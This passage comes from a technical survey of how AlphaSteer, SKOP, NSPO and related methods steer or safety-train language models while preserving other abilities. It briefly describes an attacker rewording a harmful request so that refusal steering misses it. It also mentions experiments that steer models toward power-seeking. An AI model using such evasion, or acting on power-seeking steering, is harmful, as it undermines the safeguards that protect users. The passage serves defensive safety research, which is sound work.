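The steering rule is therefore

h′ = h + α(w · h)r

AlphaSteer steers every prompt along the same vector r and varies only the amount. w · h is a harmfulness score. The regression fits this score to a target of 1 on harmful prompts, and the projector keeps it near 0 on the sampled harmless ones.

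This score has no threshold, so a prompt that looks slightly harmful gets a small push toward refusal, and a prompt with a negative score gets a push away from it. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Canesse and colleagues also tested, instead adds a fixed vector if the prompt's similarity to a learned "unsafe" direction passes a threshold, and adds nothing otherwise.

### Harmful prompts that look harmless

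Suppose the sampled harmless activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so P keeps only the third entry. If the harmful training prompts have the activation (1, 0, 1) and we ignore the size penalty, then w = (0, 0, 1) and the score equals the activation's third entry.

A disguised harmful request might have activation (1, 1, 0.1) and a new harmless prompt (1, 0, 0.2), giving them scores of 0.1 and 0.2. Pushing the harmful request by the full r requires α = 10, which pushes the harmless prompt by 2r. Because α multiplies both scores, no strength can push the harmful request harder than the harmless one. If a harmful activation lies in the harmless span, its score is zero and no strength can push it, just as AlphaEdit cannot change the output for a key in the span of its protected keys.

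An attacker can therefore try to find wording that moves a harmful request's activation toward the harmless span. The developer can respond by adding such requests to H_m, but the regression then has to use smaller differences between harmful and harmless activations. This makes w longer, because w needs a length of at least 1/‖Pm‖ to give an activation m a score of 1. A longer w magnifies any parts of harmless activations that the projector has left in place.

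### The cutoff and the steering strength

As with AlphaEdit's keys, a large harmless sample usually leaves no exact null space. But AlphaSteer keeps a fixed percentage p of the directions, whereas AlphaEdit uses an eigenvalue cutoff. With p = 50 and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, AlphaSteer's projector deletes 2,048 directions however large or small their eigenvalues are, far more than the few dozen that AlphaEdit deletes by default.

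If τ is the largest eigenvalue among the directions that P keeps, the scores of the sampled harmless activations satisfy

Σ (w · h_b)² ≤ τ‖w‖²

Each harmless activation moves by α|w · h_b|‖r‖, so the bound on this movement grows in proportion to the strength α. A larger p preserves more of what distinguishes harmful prompts, which allows a shorter w, but it raises τ. The bound covers only the sampled activations at one steered layer.

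Over several layers, leakage can grow faster than the steering strength. Suppose we steer at 16 layers with the same w and r, and the layers do nothing else. Each step multiplies the score by 1 + α(w · r). If w · r = 0.2, a prompt with an initial score of s receives a total push of about 18s times r at α = 0.5 and about 87s times r at α = 1, so doubling the strength makes the leakage almost five times as large. If w · r is negative, the score shrinks from layer to layer. The same growth occurs on harmful prompts, so the method does not become less selective in relative terms. But the added leakage can make the model refuse a harmless prompt.

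The size penalty β offers little protection when there are many harmful examples. If 1,500 harmful prompts share the same component outside the harmless span, with squared length q, their score is 1500q/(β + 1500q). At β = 10, the value Canesse and colleagues used throughout, the score is 0.94 for q = 0.1 and falls to one half only at q ≈ 0.007.

The effect of a given β also depends on the size of a model's activations, which varies widely. Canesse and colleagues selected a fixed-vector strength of 550 for Gemma-3-4B but 0.25 for Mistral-7B. For AlphaSteer, they selected 0.15 for Gemma and 1.3 for Mistral (omitting the minus signs in their table, which probably reflect a convention in the code). We would expect the reversed order if the same penalty shrank the scores much more in Mistral, whose activations are apparently smaller.

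### Which tokens the guarantee covers

H_b contains one activation per prompt, from the last token. The input-side theorem requires the edit to add zero at every token, so whether the last token is enough depends on where a program computes the score.

A program could compute the score w · h once per layer, at the last token of the prompt, and use it for the whole answer. If the score is zero at every steered layer, the program adds nothing and the answer cannot change. If the program instead recomputes the score at each token, the score has to be zero at every token to guarantee the same answer, but H_b contains no tokens from the model's answers. A harmless request for code could then score zero at its last token, while the code itself gets a high score and the model stops partway through to refuse.

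Canesse and colleagues' update rule has no token index, so it doesn't specify whether to recompute the update at each token. Doing so would fit common practice, since *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) notes that most steering methods act on every generated token. It adds that this makes the text less fluent as the change in behavior grows.

The sampled activations may not cover even the start of an answer. When Canesse and colleagues collected activations for AlphaSteer, they left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A chat model normally receives this marker before it answers, so it predicts the first word from a later position than the one they sampled.

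Adding the tokens of harmless answers to H_b would cover these positions but quickly use up the directions available for steering. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, as few as 41 harmless conversations of 100 tokens each could span the whole space.

### Testing prompts close to the harmful ones

Canesse and colleagues had no steering method of their own in the comparison. They collected harmful requests that each model had answered, checked the answers by hand, and kept 50 requests per model. For each request, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants (such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings) and ten harmless neighbors. Five neighbors kept the structure of the request but gave it a harmless purpose. The other five used its most alarming words in a harmless question. For example, a request for five ways to silence a pistol might become a request for five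 ways to silence a squeaky door, or a question about how pistols work.

An automatic classifier then labeled each response as a refusal or not. In the table, "harmful refused" is the share of the original requests and their variants that the model refused, and "harmless answered" is the share of neighbors that it did not refuse. Each cell gives the rate before and after AlphaSteer.

| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless answered (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
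| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 92.5 | 98.6 → 94.2 | −4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 → 73.2 | 99.2 → 95.8 | −10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 → 87.7 | 97.1 → 73.8 | −2.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 → 65.8 | 98.8 → 94.8 | −10.20 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 → 79.7 | 98.6 → 74.8 | – |

AlphaSteer made every model refuse many more harmful requests. On the four smaller models, it preserved an average of 89.7% of harmless neighbors, compared with 51.5% for the fixed vector, 80.3% for CAST and 83.1% for AdaSteer. AdaSteer also adjusts to the prompt, but its formula includes constant terms and limits on steering strength. AdaSteer led to more refusals of harmful prompts than AlphaSteer did, 85.3% against 79.8%.

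The results differed for Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. With AlphaSteer, it refused the largest share of harmful prompts but answered the smallest share of harmless neighbors. With the fixed vector, it answered 94.5% of the harmless neighbors but refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts, so part of the difference may come from how strongly each method steered.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the additional refusals were mainly on harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, and much less on harmless prompts with alarming words. A linear score could easily produce this pattern. If harmful requests often share a format that the harmless sample lacks, the regression can raise the score for that format, and any harmless prompt in the same format is then partly steered toward refusal. Canesse and colleagues drew their harmless sample from general collections of prompts.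 The additional refusals remained even though they chose the steering strength using separate validation prompts that included both kinds of harmless prompt.

Measurement flaws are unlikely to explain a loss this large. The classifier agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed refusals more often than it mislabeled answers as refusals, so the harmless scores are slightly too high. When a different language model wrote the neighbors, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.2% of the harmless ones, almost the same as before.

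The MMLU losses are also hard to reconcile with steering that vanishes on harmless prompts. Two models lost about ten points each on these ordinary exam questions but still answered about 95% of the harmless neighbors, so neither measure can substitute for the other. An MMLU answer is a single token, so steering on later answer tokens cannot explain the losses. Steering must already have affected the model while it read the question, either because such questions lie outside the harmless sample or because the approximate projector lets some steering through even on prompts like those in the sample. Comparing w · h on the exam questions and the harmless sample would show which.

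CAST lost only 0.07 MMLU points on Llama-3.1-8B. It has an exact input-side guarantee: the model runs as it did before on every prompt that does not open the gate. But with CAST the model answered only 70.8% of harmless neighbors, fewer than with AlphaSteer, and the extra refusals can only have come from prompts that opened the gate. This kind of guarantee is useful to a developer who can predict which prompts will leave the gate closed.

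In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extended null-space steering to models that also take images. Junfeng Fang co-wrote that paper too, so it is more a further development of the idea than an independent check.

### A comparison with a learned gate

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) compares AlphaSteer with a new method, DSAS. At each steered layer, DSAS trains a classifier to distinguish activations on unwanted text from those on ordinary text. For each token, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, which scales the strength of an existing steering method. That number never reaches exactly 0, so DSAS doesn't guarantee zero steering on harmless prompts either.

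The task was to reduce toxic language, not to produce refusals. Each method learned from sets of 32 sentences, some toxic and some not. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues then measured how toxic the models' continuations were on a separate set of prompts. They also measured accuracy on MMLU and perplexity (how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, relative to the original model. The table shows the remaining toxicity in percent.

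| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Fixed vector | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

Within the same limits on lost ability, DSAS did better than AlphaSteer on all three models, and the plain fixed vector did better than AlphaSteer on two of them. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the steering strength, DSAS again had a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on each model, with the largest gap on Qwen2.5-7B.

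They attribute the gap to overfitting. For a model with D-dimensional activations, AlphaSteer learns a matrix with D² entries, whereas a DSAS classifier has about D parameters. But if every regression target is the same vector r, as in the published equations, the matrix always has the form rwᵀ. Once r is known, only the D entries of w remain to be fitted, so the two methods have about the same number of parameters. The more important difference may be that DSAS first reduces the activations to five principal components (the directions in which the training activations vary most), while AlphaSteer fits w in every direction that its projector keeps. With only 32 toxic sentences, many choices of w can separate them from the harmless ones by accident.

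An exact null space can also guarantee little when the sample is this small. Even 64 harmless activations span at most 64 dimensions, so AlphaSteer could have added exactly zero to all of them. A new harmless sentence could still have gotten a nonzero score from its components outside those dimensions, which make up most of the space.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer to the average activation of each sentence instead of the last token's activation. They found that this gave more robust results, so it probably helped AlphaSteer in the comparison. But it doesn't guarantee that individual tokens go unsteered. If two tokens have scores of 1 and −1, their average is zero, yet steering each token separately pushes the first along r and the second in the opposite direction.

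The experiment favored DSAS in other ways. Its designers chose the task and the small training sets, and they describe small samples as the setting DSAS is meant for. In tests by Canesse and colleagues, AlphaSteer had far more data, with 1,500 harmful prompts, and was clearly more selective than a fixed vector on the four smaller models. Those tests did not include DSAS, so we can't tell from them whether DSAS would keep its advantage with more data or on refusals.

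## SKOP: steering attention without moving it off important tokens

While AlphaSteer tries to add nothing on harmless prompts, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections) steers every prompt and limits what the steering can change inside attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that one form of steering damages a model's abilities mainly by moving attention away from tokens that matter for the task. Their analysis starts from an exact condition for leaving attention unchanged, which holds despite attention's softmax.

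### Queries, keys and values

Each attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the normalized activation by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query q with the key k_j of each token j up to and including the current one:

s_j = q · k_j / √m

Here m is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns the scores s_j into attention weights w_j, which are positive and add up to one. The head outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

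Query steering replaces q with q + λr at every token, where λ sets the strength. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues introduced this form of steering in *DISCO* (2025). They compute r separately for each head, as the average query on examples of a behavior minus the average query on counterexamples.

### When steering leaves attention unchanged

Steering changes the score of token j by λ(r · k_j)/√m. The softmax makes the ratio of two weights equal to the exponential of the difference between their scores, so the new weights w′ satisfy

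w′_j / w′_l = (w_j / w_l) · exp(λ r · (k_j − k_l) / √m)

Torop and colleagues derive this formula, which implies that query steering leaves attention unchanged if and only if r is orthogonal to every difference between two keys. If r is orthogonal to all these differences, every exponent is zero and the ratios between weights stay the same. Since the weights add up to one, they stay the same too. If r · (k_j − k_l) is not zero for some pair, any nonzero λ changes the ratio for that pair, so at least one of the two weights must change.

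Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the original query gives each a weight of 0.5. If we ignore the division by √m, adding (1, 1) to the query raises both scores by 1. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so the weights stay at 0.5. Adding (1, 0) instead raises only the first score, which changes the weights to about 0.73 and 0.27.

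In the notation of the linear theory, the differences between keys are the rows of a readout C, which changes with the prompt, and r must lie in the null space of C. If the condition holds in every steered head on a given prompt, the guarantee is exact for that prompt at any steering strength, by the same layer-by-layer argument as AlphaEdit's.

Few prompts allow such a vector. A prompt of n tokens can have n − 1 linearly independent key differences, and a key in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 entries. A prompt of 129 tokens can therefore rule out every vector except zero.

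If r is only nearly orthogonal to the differences, the weights can change, but only by a limited amount. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that no weight changes by more than half of the largest change in any score. Subtracting the same constant from every score change doesn't affect the weights, so we can tighten the bound to a quarter of the gap between the largest and smallest score changes. In the example with (1, 0), the gap is 1, so the bound is 0.25, and the actual change is 0.23. The bound covers one head at one step, with the keys held fixed.

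The formulas also leave out token positions. Llama models rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that the score reflects the distance between tokens. The condition must therefore use the rotated vectors. If a program adds r before the rotation, r is rotated differently at each query position and has to satisfy the condition at all of them. Two tokens with identical keys before the rotation can also have different keys after it.

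### Why full protection leaves no steering

Query steering can affect the model only through attention weights, so it would have no effect if it left those weights unchanged on every prompt. An exact guarantee is therefore useful only if r is orthogonal to the key differences on protected prompts but not on the prompts where the developer wants a different answer.

Luo and colleagues tested whether such a separation is at least approximately possible. They collected keys from ordinary tasks, subtracted the mean key and computed the main directions in which the keys vary. They then removed those directions from r, much as AlphaSteer removes the main directions of harmless activations. As they removed more directions, the steered model did better on ordinary tasks but became less truthful. Removing directions that carried only 20% of the variance eliminated most of the steering effect.

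The directions along which keys vary most are thus largely the ones that steering needs. But the test may overstate the conflict, because attention compares only keys within the same prompt. If the mean was taken over all prompts together, the variance also includes differences between prompts, and removing those weakens the steering without protecting anything.

### Protecting the balance between two sets of tokens

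SKOP has a weaker goal. At each step, it divides the tokens for a given head into a focus set, the smallest set that receives at least 80% of the attention, and a tail, which contains the rest. On ordinary prompts averaging about 250 tokens, the focus set had fewer than 30 tokens. SKOP is designed to keep attention from moving from the focus set to the tail, but it allows attention to move within each set.

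If we demanded this exactly for every pair of tokens, the goal would be no weaker than before. Suppose r is orthogonal to a − b for every focus key a and every tail key b. For any two focus keys,

a₁ − a₂ = (a₁ − b) − (a₂ − b)

so r is orthogonal to their difference as well, and the same argument applies to two tail keys. All the scores then shift equally, and the steering does nothing. SKOP keeps some effect because it removes only the strongest directions of the focus–tail differences.

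Preserving only the total weight on the focus set would be easier. Luo and colleagues show that the rate of change of this total's log-odds is a weighted average of the differences between focus and tail score changes. For a single query, whether the total changes to first order therefore depends on one direction, the attention-weighted average of the focus keys minus that of the tail keys. But this direction varies from query to query, whereas SKOP uses one fixed projector per head.

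To build the projector, SKOP runs the unsteered model on 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from sets of math problems, general instructions, questions about everyday physics and reading comprehension. For each head, it averages the matrix (a − b)(a − b)ᵀ over randomly chosen pairs of a focus key and a tail key. Call the average G. The mean squared change that steering causes in the score gap between a focus token and a tail token is then

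(λ²/m) rᵀGr

SKOP next takes the eigenvectors of G in descending order of eigenvalue, until their eigenvalues add up to 90% of the total. It then uses a projector to remove these directions from r.

Finally, SKOP ranks the heads by rᵀGr/‖r‖², the risk per unit of steering, and uses the projected vector only in the top 20%. The other 80% receive the original r. In most heads the risk is close to zero, so projecting there would weaken the steering for little benefit.

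Suppose a head has two focus keys, (3, 1) and (3, −1), and one tail key, (0, 0). Then G has the entries 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first axis accounts for exactly 90% of the total, so SKOP removes it. A steering vector of (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1). With an original query of (1, 0), and again ignoring √m, the weights are:

| Steering vector | Focus token (3, 1) | Focus token (3, −1) | Tail token |
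| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Original, (−1, 1) | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Projected, (0, 1) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The original vector increases the tail's weight tenfold. The projected vector leaves the total weight on the focus tokens almost unchanged but moves most of that weight to one of them. An exact version would also have to remove the second axis, which would leave only the zero vector.

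SKOP had a similar effect on real attention. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward seeking power at λ = 4, plain query steering lowered the focus set's weight by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases (each case is one head at one step). SKOP reduced this share to 10%. Losses of at least 25 points fell from 10% of cases to 1%. SKOP reduced leakage but has no stated limit on it for any particular prompt, so it does not reach the "bounded" rung of the ladder.

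### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The main experiments steered the model toward four behaviors and then measured its performance on ordinary benchmarks. For three of them, another language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior. For one of these, "corrigibility", a higher score means that steering worked, not that the model became safer, because the questions come from a subset that Torop and colleagues describe as eliciting behavior less in line with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The fourth behavior, truthfulness, was measured as the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

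The table gives percent correct on ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (math word problems). Attention-input steering adds a vector to the normalized activation from which an attention head computes its queries, keys and values. SADI amplifies selected head outputs in proportion to their size on the current input.

| Method | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
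| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Fixed vector in residual stream | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Attention-input steering | 3.01 | 81.6 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| CAST | 2.28 | 58.2 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| SADI | 2.49 | 75.9 | 48.8 | 58.6 |
| Plain query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the effect of plain query steering and avoided most of its damage. Other methods made the model more truthful, but all of them lowered its scores on the ordinary benchmarks more than SKOP did.

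The GSM8K scores come from only 100 questions, so each has a standard error of almost five points. That makes the size of SKOP's loss uncertain, but the 53-point loss under plain query steering is far too large to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also chose each method's strength to maximize the steering score, without limiting the damage to other abilities. A developer who wanted to preserve math ability would have used plain query steering at a lower strength and lost less. Even so, SKOP preserved the model's abilities better across the whole range of strengths they tried.

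At a fixed strength of λ = 5, steering toward power-seeking lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75% to 53% with plain query steering and to 70% with SKOP. The power-seeking scores were almost equal, at 2.50 and 2.43. Some of the errors are consistent with misplaced attention. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total including a tip of one fifth. With plain query steering, the model replied that the cost of the pizza was not given. Plain query steering led to false claims of missing information in 11% of answers, compared with 1% for SKOP and none without steering.

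With SKOP, the model correctly answered $18, then added that precise financial transactions are a step toward building influence and wealth. The protected behavior here is getting the right answer. The text around the answer still changes, so SKOP cannot help a developer who needs the whole output to stay the same.

SKOP also shortens the steering vector, and weaker steering alone could explain the better benchmark scores. To check this, Luo and colleagues steered toward truthfulness at λ = 4 and compared SKOP with simpler changes to the same 20% of heads. "Ability" is the average score on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

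| Treatment of the riskiest 20% of heads | TruthfulQA | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vector | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| No steering in these heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Original vector, shortened to SKOP's length | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP's projected vector | 64.1 | 62.6 |

SKOP's projection recovered 33 points of ability, while shortening the vector without changing its direction recovered only 7. The recovery therefore comes much more from removing particular directions than from reducing the vector's length. When the experimenters steered only the risky heads, the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness but only 21% of the loss in ability.

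On Gemma-9B, GSM8K accuracy was 79.0% without steering, 20.4% with plain query steering and 66.4% with SKOP. It is less clear how much of the steering effect SKOP keeps on this model, because the paper reports two different power-seeking scores for plain steering. The score is 1.93 in the main comparison, below SKOP's 2.25, but 2.61 in a later test of SKOP's settings. The unsteered score is 1.62, so if 2.61 is correct, SKOP keeps only about two thirds of plain steering's gain. However, attention-input steering also scored 2.61 in the main comparison, so the later figure may belong to that method.

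### Long prompts

A long prompt has more tokens that attention can wrongly shift to. Luo and colleagues hid a piece of information in up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text and asked Llama-3.1-8B to retrieve it, while steering the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with plain query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

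The steering effect also weakened less with SKOP. With plain query steering, the share of answers in quotation marks fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000. With SKOP, it fell from 84.6% to 71.6%. These results come from one model and a harmless formatting task, so the advantage may not carry over to steering for safety.

### Where the protection can fail

SKOP protects the attention patterns it finds in its calibration prompts. Those prompts included GSM8K problems, so the GSM8K result partly measures how well SKOP protects a task it was calibrated on. A poor choice of prompts weakens the protection but doesn't eliminate it. When Luo and colleagues used only one kind of calibration prompt, the average score on four benchmarks ranged from 42.7 for reading comprehension to 52.4 for general instructions. The average was 55.5 with the mixed set, 26.6 with plain query steering and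 59.6 with no steering.

An average can still hide larger losses on individual benchmarks. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, proposes choosing the strongest steering that keeps capability losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. SKOP's average loss of 4.1 points would meet the 5-point limit, but its losses of 5.3 points on HellaSwag and 8.6 on GSM8K would not. Raj studied steering in the residual stream and found that interventions that passed the protected benchmarks could still damage untested abilities.

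The focus set may also contain the wrong tokens, because a head can give a token a lot of attention without using much information from it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt in Llama-3.1-405B went to the marker at the start of the text. In a head with this pattern, the marker could make up nearly the whole focus set, leaving the words that carry the meaning in the tail. SKOP would then do little to stop steering from shifting attention among those words.

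Keeping attention on the marker can still be useful. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker. Because the marker's value vector is very small, the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Steering that pulled attention off the marker would activate the head on text where it is normally inactive.

SKOP also treats each head separately, while steering acts on all of them at once. Small changes in many heads can add up in the residual stream, and 80% of the heads have no projection. Once steering changes an early layer's output, the keys in later layers change too. SKOP records its keys from an unsteered model, so its projectors for later layers may target directions that no longer matter most. This problem could not arise under the exact condition, because the early layers would not change. A developer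 could reduce it by recomputing the projectors from the lowest layer to the highest with steering switched on, as MEMIT does with its keys, but the projectors would then depend on the steering vector and its strength.

As with AlphaSteer, the calibration text omits the model's own answers, so the projectors do not account for the keys that a steered answer creates, such as those of the remark about influence and wealth.

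### Steering outside the queries

Developers more often steer the residual stream, a case Luo and colleagues leave to future work. Steering there affects queries, keys, values and feed-forward steps, so the output could still change even if the attention weights stayed the same.

Without position rotations, attention-input steering adds the same vector to every key, which shifts all of a query's scores equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The change to the queries has to meet the same condition as before. But the steering also adds a vector to every value, and since the attention weights add up to one, the head's output moves by exactly that vector on every prompt, whatever condition the keys meet.

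For refusals, the value vectors seem to matter more than the attention weights. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models toward and away from refusing while holding all attention scores at their unsteered levels. The steering lost less than a tenth of its effect. A developer can therefore leave attention unchanged and still make a model refuse, but the same steering can affect harmless prompts through the value vectors.

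## Safety training restricted to directions that preserve old outputs

AlphaEdit calculates each weight change directly, and steering doesn't change the weights. Developers more often make a model safer by training it, which changes many weight matrices over a long series of small steps. A guarantee for training has to cover all the steps combined, because errors too small to notice in one step can add up.

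### Projecting every training step

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEdit's projection at every step of safety training. Its method, NSPO, builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and a separate classifier scores their safety. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

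Let G be the gradient of the safety loss with respect to a weight matrix W. Ordinary training replaces W with W − ηG, where η is the learning rate. NSPO uses

W ← W − ηGP

Before training, NSPO runs 1,000 general prompts (instructions, math and code) through the model and records the inputs to W as the columns of K. It then builds the projector P from KKᵀ as AlphaEdit does, treating eigenvalues up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ as zero.

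If PK is exactly zero, then (W − ηGP)K = WK, so the step does not change the matrix's output on the recorded inputs. After T steps, the weights are

W₀ − (η₁G₁ + ⋯ + η_TG_T)P

and they still send K to W₀K. With an exact null space, no error accumulates, however many steps the training takes. If the developer projects every matrix that training changes, freezes all other weights and records every token, AlphaEdit's input-side theorem extends this result to the whole network. As with AlphaEdit, the projector then never needs updating.

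Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step cannot increase the safety loss. To first order, the loss changes by

−η⟨G, GP⟩ = −η‖GP‖²

where ⟨G, GP⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose G has the single row (3, 4) and P keeps only the second entry. The projected gradient is (0, 4), so the loss falls by 16η, compared with 25η without the projection. The theorem does not limit how much progress the projection can cost, and if GP is zero, training stops. Sun and colleagues raise the same concern about the projection in SAVeR², which can remove much of the safety gradient when safety and reasoning conflict strongly.

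GRPO normally includes a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the base model's token probabilities. Niu and colleagues drop it because it pulls the model back toward unsafe answers. The projector doesn't replace this penalty, because GRPO computes the penalty on answers to the safety-training prompts, while the projector protects outputs on general prompts. Without the penalty, little in NSPO limits how far training moves the weights.

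### Results on fourteen benchmarks

Niu and colleagues trained two models on about 11,000 safety examples. Each cell in the table shows the result before and after training. The first seven rows give the percentage of harmful responses (lower is better), and the other seven give accuracy or a similar score (higher is better).

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 1.36 → 0.06 | 1.28 → 0.29 |
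| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 → 2.23 | 2.95 → 0.52 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 → 0.18 | 13.83 → 0.50 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00 → 1.33 | 3.00 → 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 → 16.81 | 41.88 → 19.54 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89 → 0.12 | 3.26 → 0.11 |
| ALERT | 3.81 → 1.00 | 8.62 → 0.81 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.79 → 63.64 | 71.71 → 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate knowledge) | 23.18 → 22.47 | 27.72 → 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.15 → 93.23 | 94.35 → 94.33 |
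| GSM8K (math) | 75.44 → 76.42 | 81.65 → 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 → 27.10 | 74.80 → 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench (math and physics) | 5.70 → 5.00 | 37.80 → 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 13.37 → 13.43 | 24.07 → 24.05 |

Both models improved on every safety benchmark, and Qwen lost almost nothing on the capability tests. Llama's largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. The projector's sample included GSM8K problems and prompts from AlpacaFarm, the project behind AlpacaEval. Protection was therefore incomplete even for a kind of prompt that was in the sample.

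The rival method W-DOOR reduced Qwen's harmful responses on SORRY-Bench further, to 15.00%, but the model's GSM8K accuracy fell to 57.85%. None of the seven capability benchmarks measures refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where AlphaSteer had some of its clearest losses.

Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with GRPO, both with and without the drift penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but substantially weakened their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities, but the models were much less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and general abilities. It also took less time per training step on Llama, at 85 seconds compared with 108 for GRPO with the penalty.

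The comparison has two weaknesses. Niu and colleagues give β as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so the penalty's strength is unclear, and a different strength might have given a better balance. They also did not test GRPO with shorter, unprojected steps. Luo and colleagues ran a similar control for SKOP to separate the effect of the projection from that of a weaker intervention.

### Whether small leaks add up

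In practice NSPO's null space, like AlphaEdit's, is only approximate. The same leakage bound applies to the total weight change Δ:

‖ΔK‖ ≤ √0.0005 ‖Δ‖ ≈ 0.022 ‖Δ‖

The distance between a layer's initial and final weights therefore limits the leak in that layer. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point the same way, and with the square root of that number if they are orthogonal to one another.

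In Niu and colleagues' plots, NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO did, with or without the penalty. This is weak evidence because the plotting method, t-SNE, does not preserve distances. The bound covers only one layer, as with AlphaEdit. NSPO also computes its projectors only once, so they do not adjust when leaks in early layers change the inputs to later ones.

A stricter cutoff should reduce leakage but also lower safety somewhat. Niu and colleagues tried three cutoffs on Qwen, and the table gives the averages over six safety benchmarks and the seven capability benchmarks.

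| Cutoff | Harmful responses (%) | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.3 | 58.9 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 59.1 |
| 0.005 | 4.4 | 59.1 |
| 0.0005 | 4.7 | 59.3 |

Capability trended in the expected direction but varied by only 0.2 points across a hundredfold range of cutoffs. Since plain GRPO without the penalty did substantial damage, the projector probably helps mainly by removing the directions that general prompts use most, which all three cutoffs remove.

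Other parts of training can change protected outputs even if the null space is exact. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Suppose a projected gradient has the row (2, −1), whose product with the protected activation (1, 2) is zero. If Adam rescales the row to (1, −1), the product becomes −1. The projection must therefore come after this rescaling. NSPO's hyperparameter list does not name an optimizer.

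The list includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, including in protected directions. At NSPO's settings, 1,000 steps would shrink them by a negligible amount, at most about 0.001%. Rounding may matter more, because saving the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, can change each one by up to about 0.4%, and nothing keeps these errors in the null space.

### Protecting a loss instead of activations

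Another approach protects the model's average loss on reference examples. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGPSA, which computes one loss gradient from helpfulness data and another from truthfulness data, then removes both directions from every safety step. This excludes only two of the model's billions of weight dimensions, whereas NSPO removes many directions from the input space of each matrix.

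The guarantee is also weaker. Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe it as local and first-order, and it covers only the chosen reference losses. The gradients depend on all the weights, so they change whenever training updates any of them, and OGPSA has to recompute them regularly. The table shows results on Qwen2.5-7B for different intervals between recomputations. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, IFEval tests instruction following, and a higher StrongReject score means a safer model.

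| Training | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | StrongReject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| No projection | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 | 63.60 |
| Gradients computed once | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 | 65.07 |
| Recomputed every 10 steps | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 | 65.04 |
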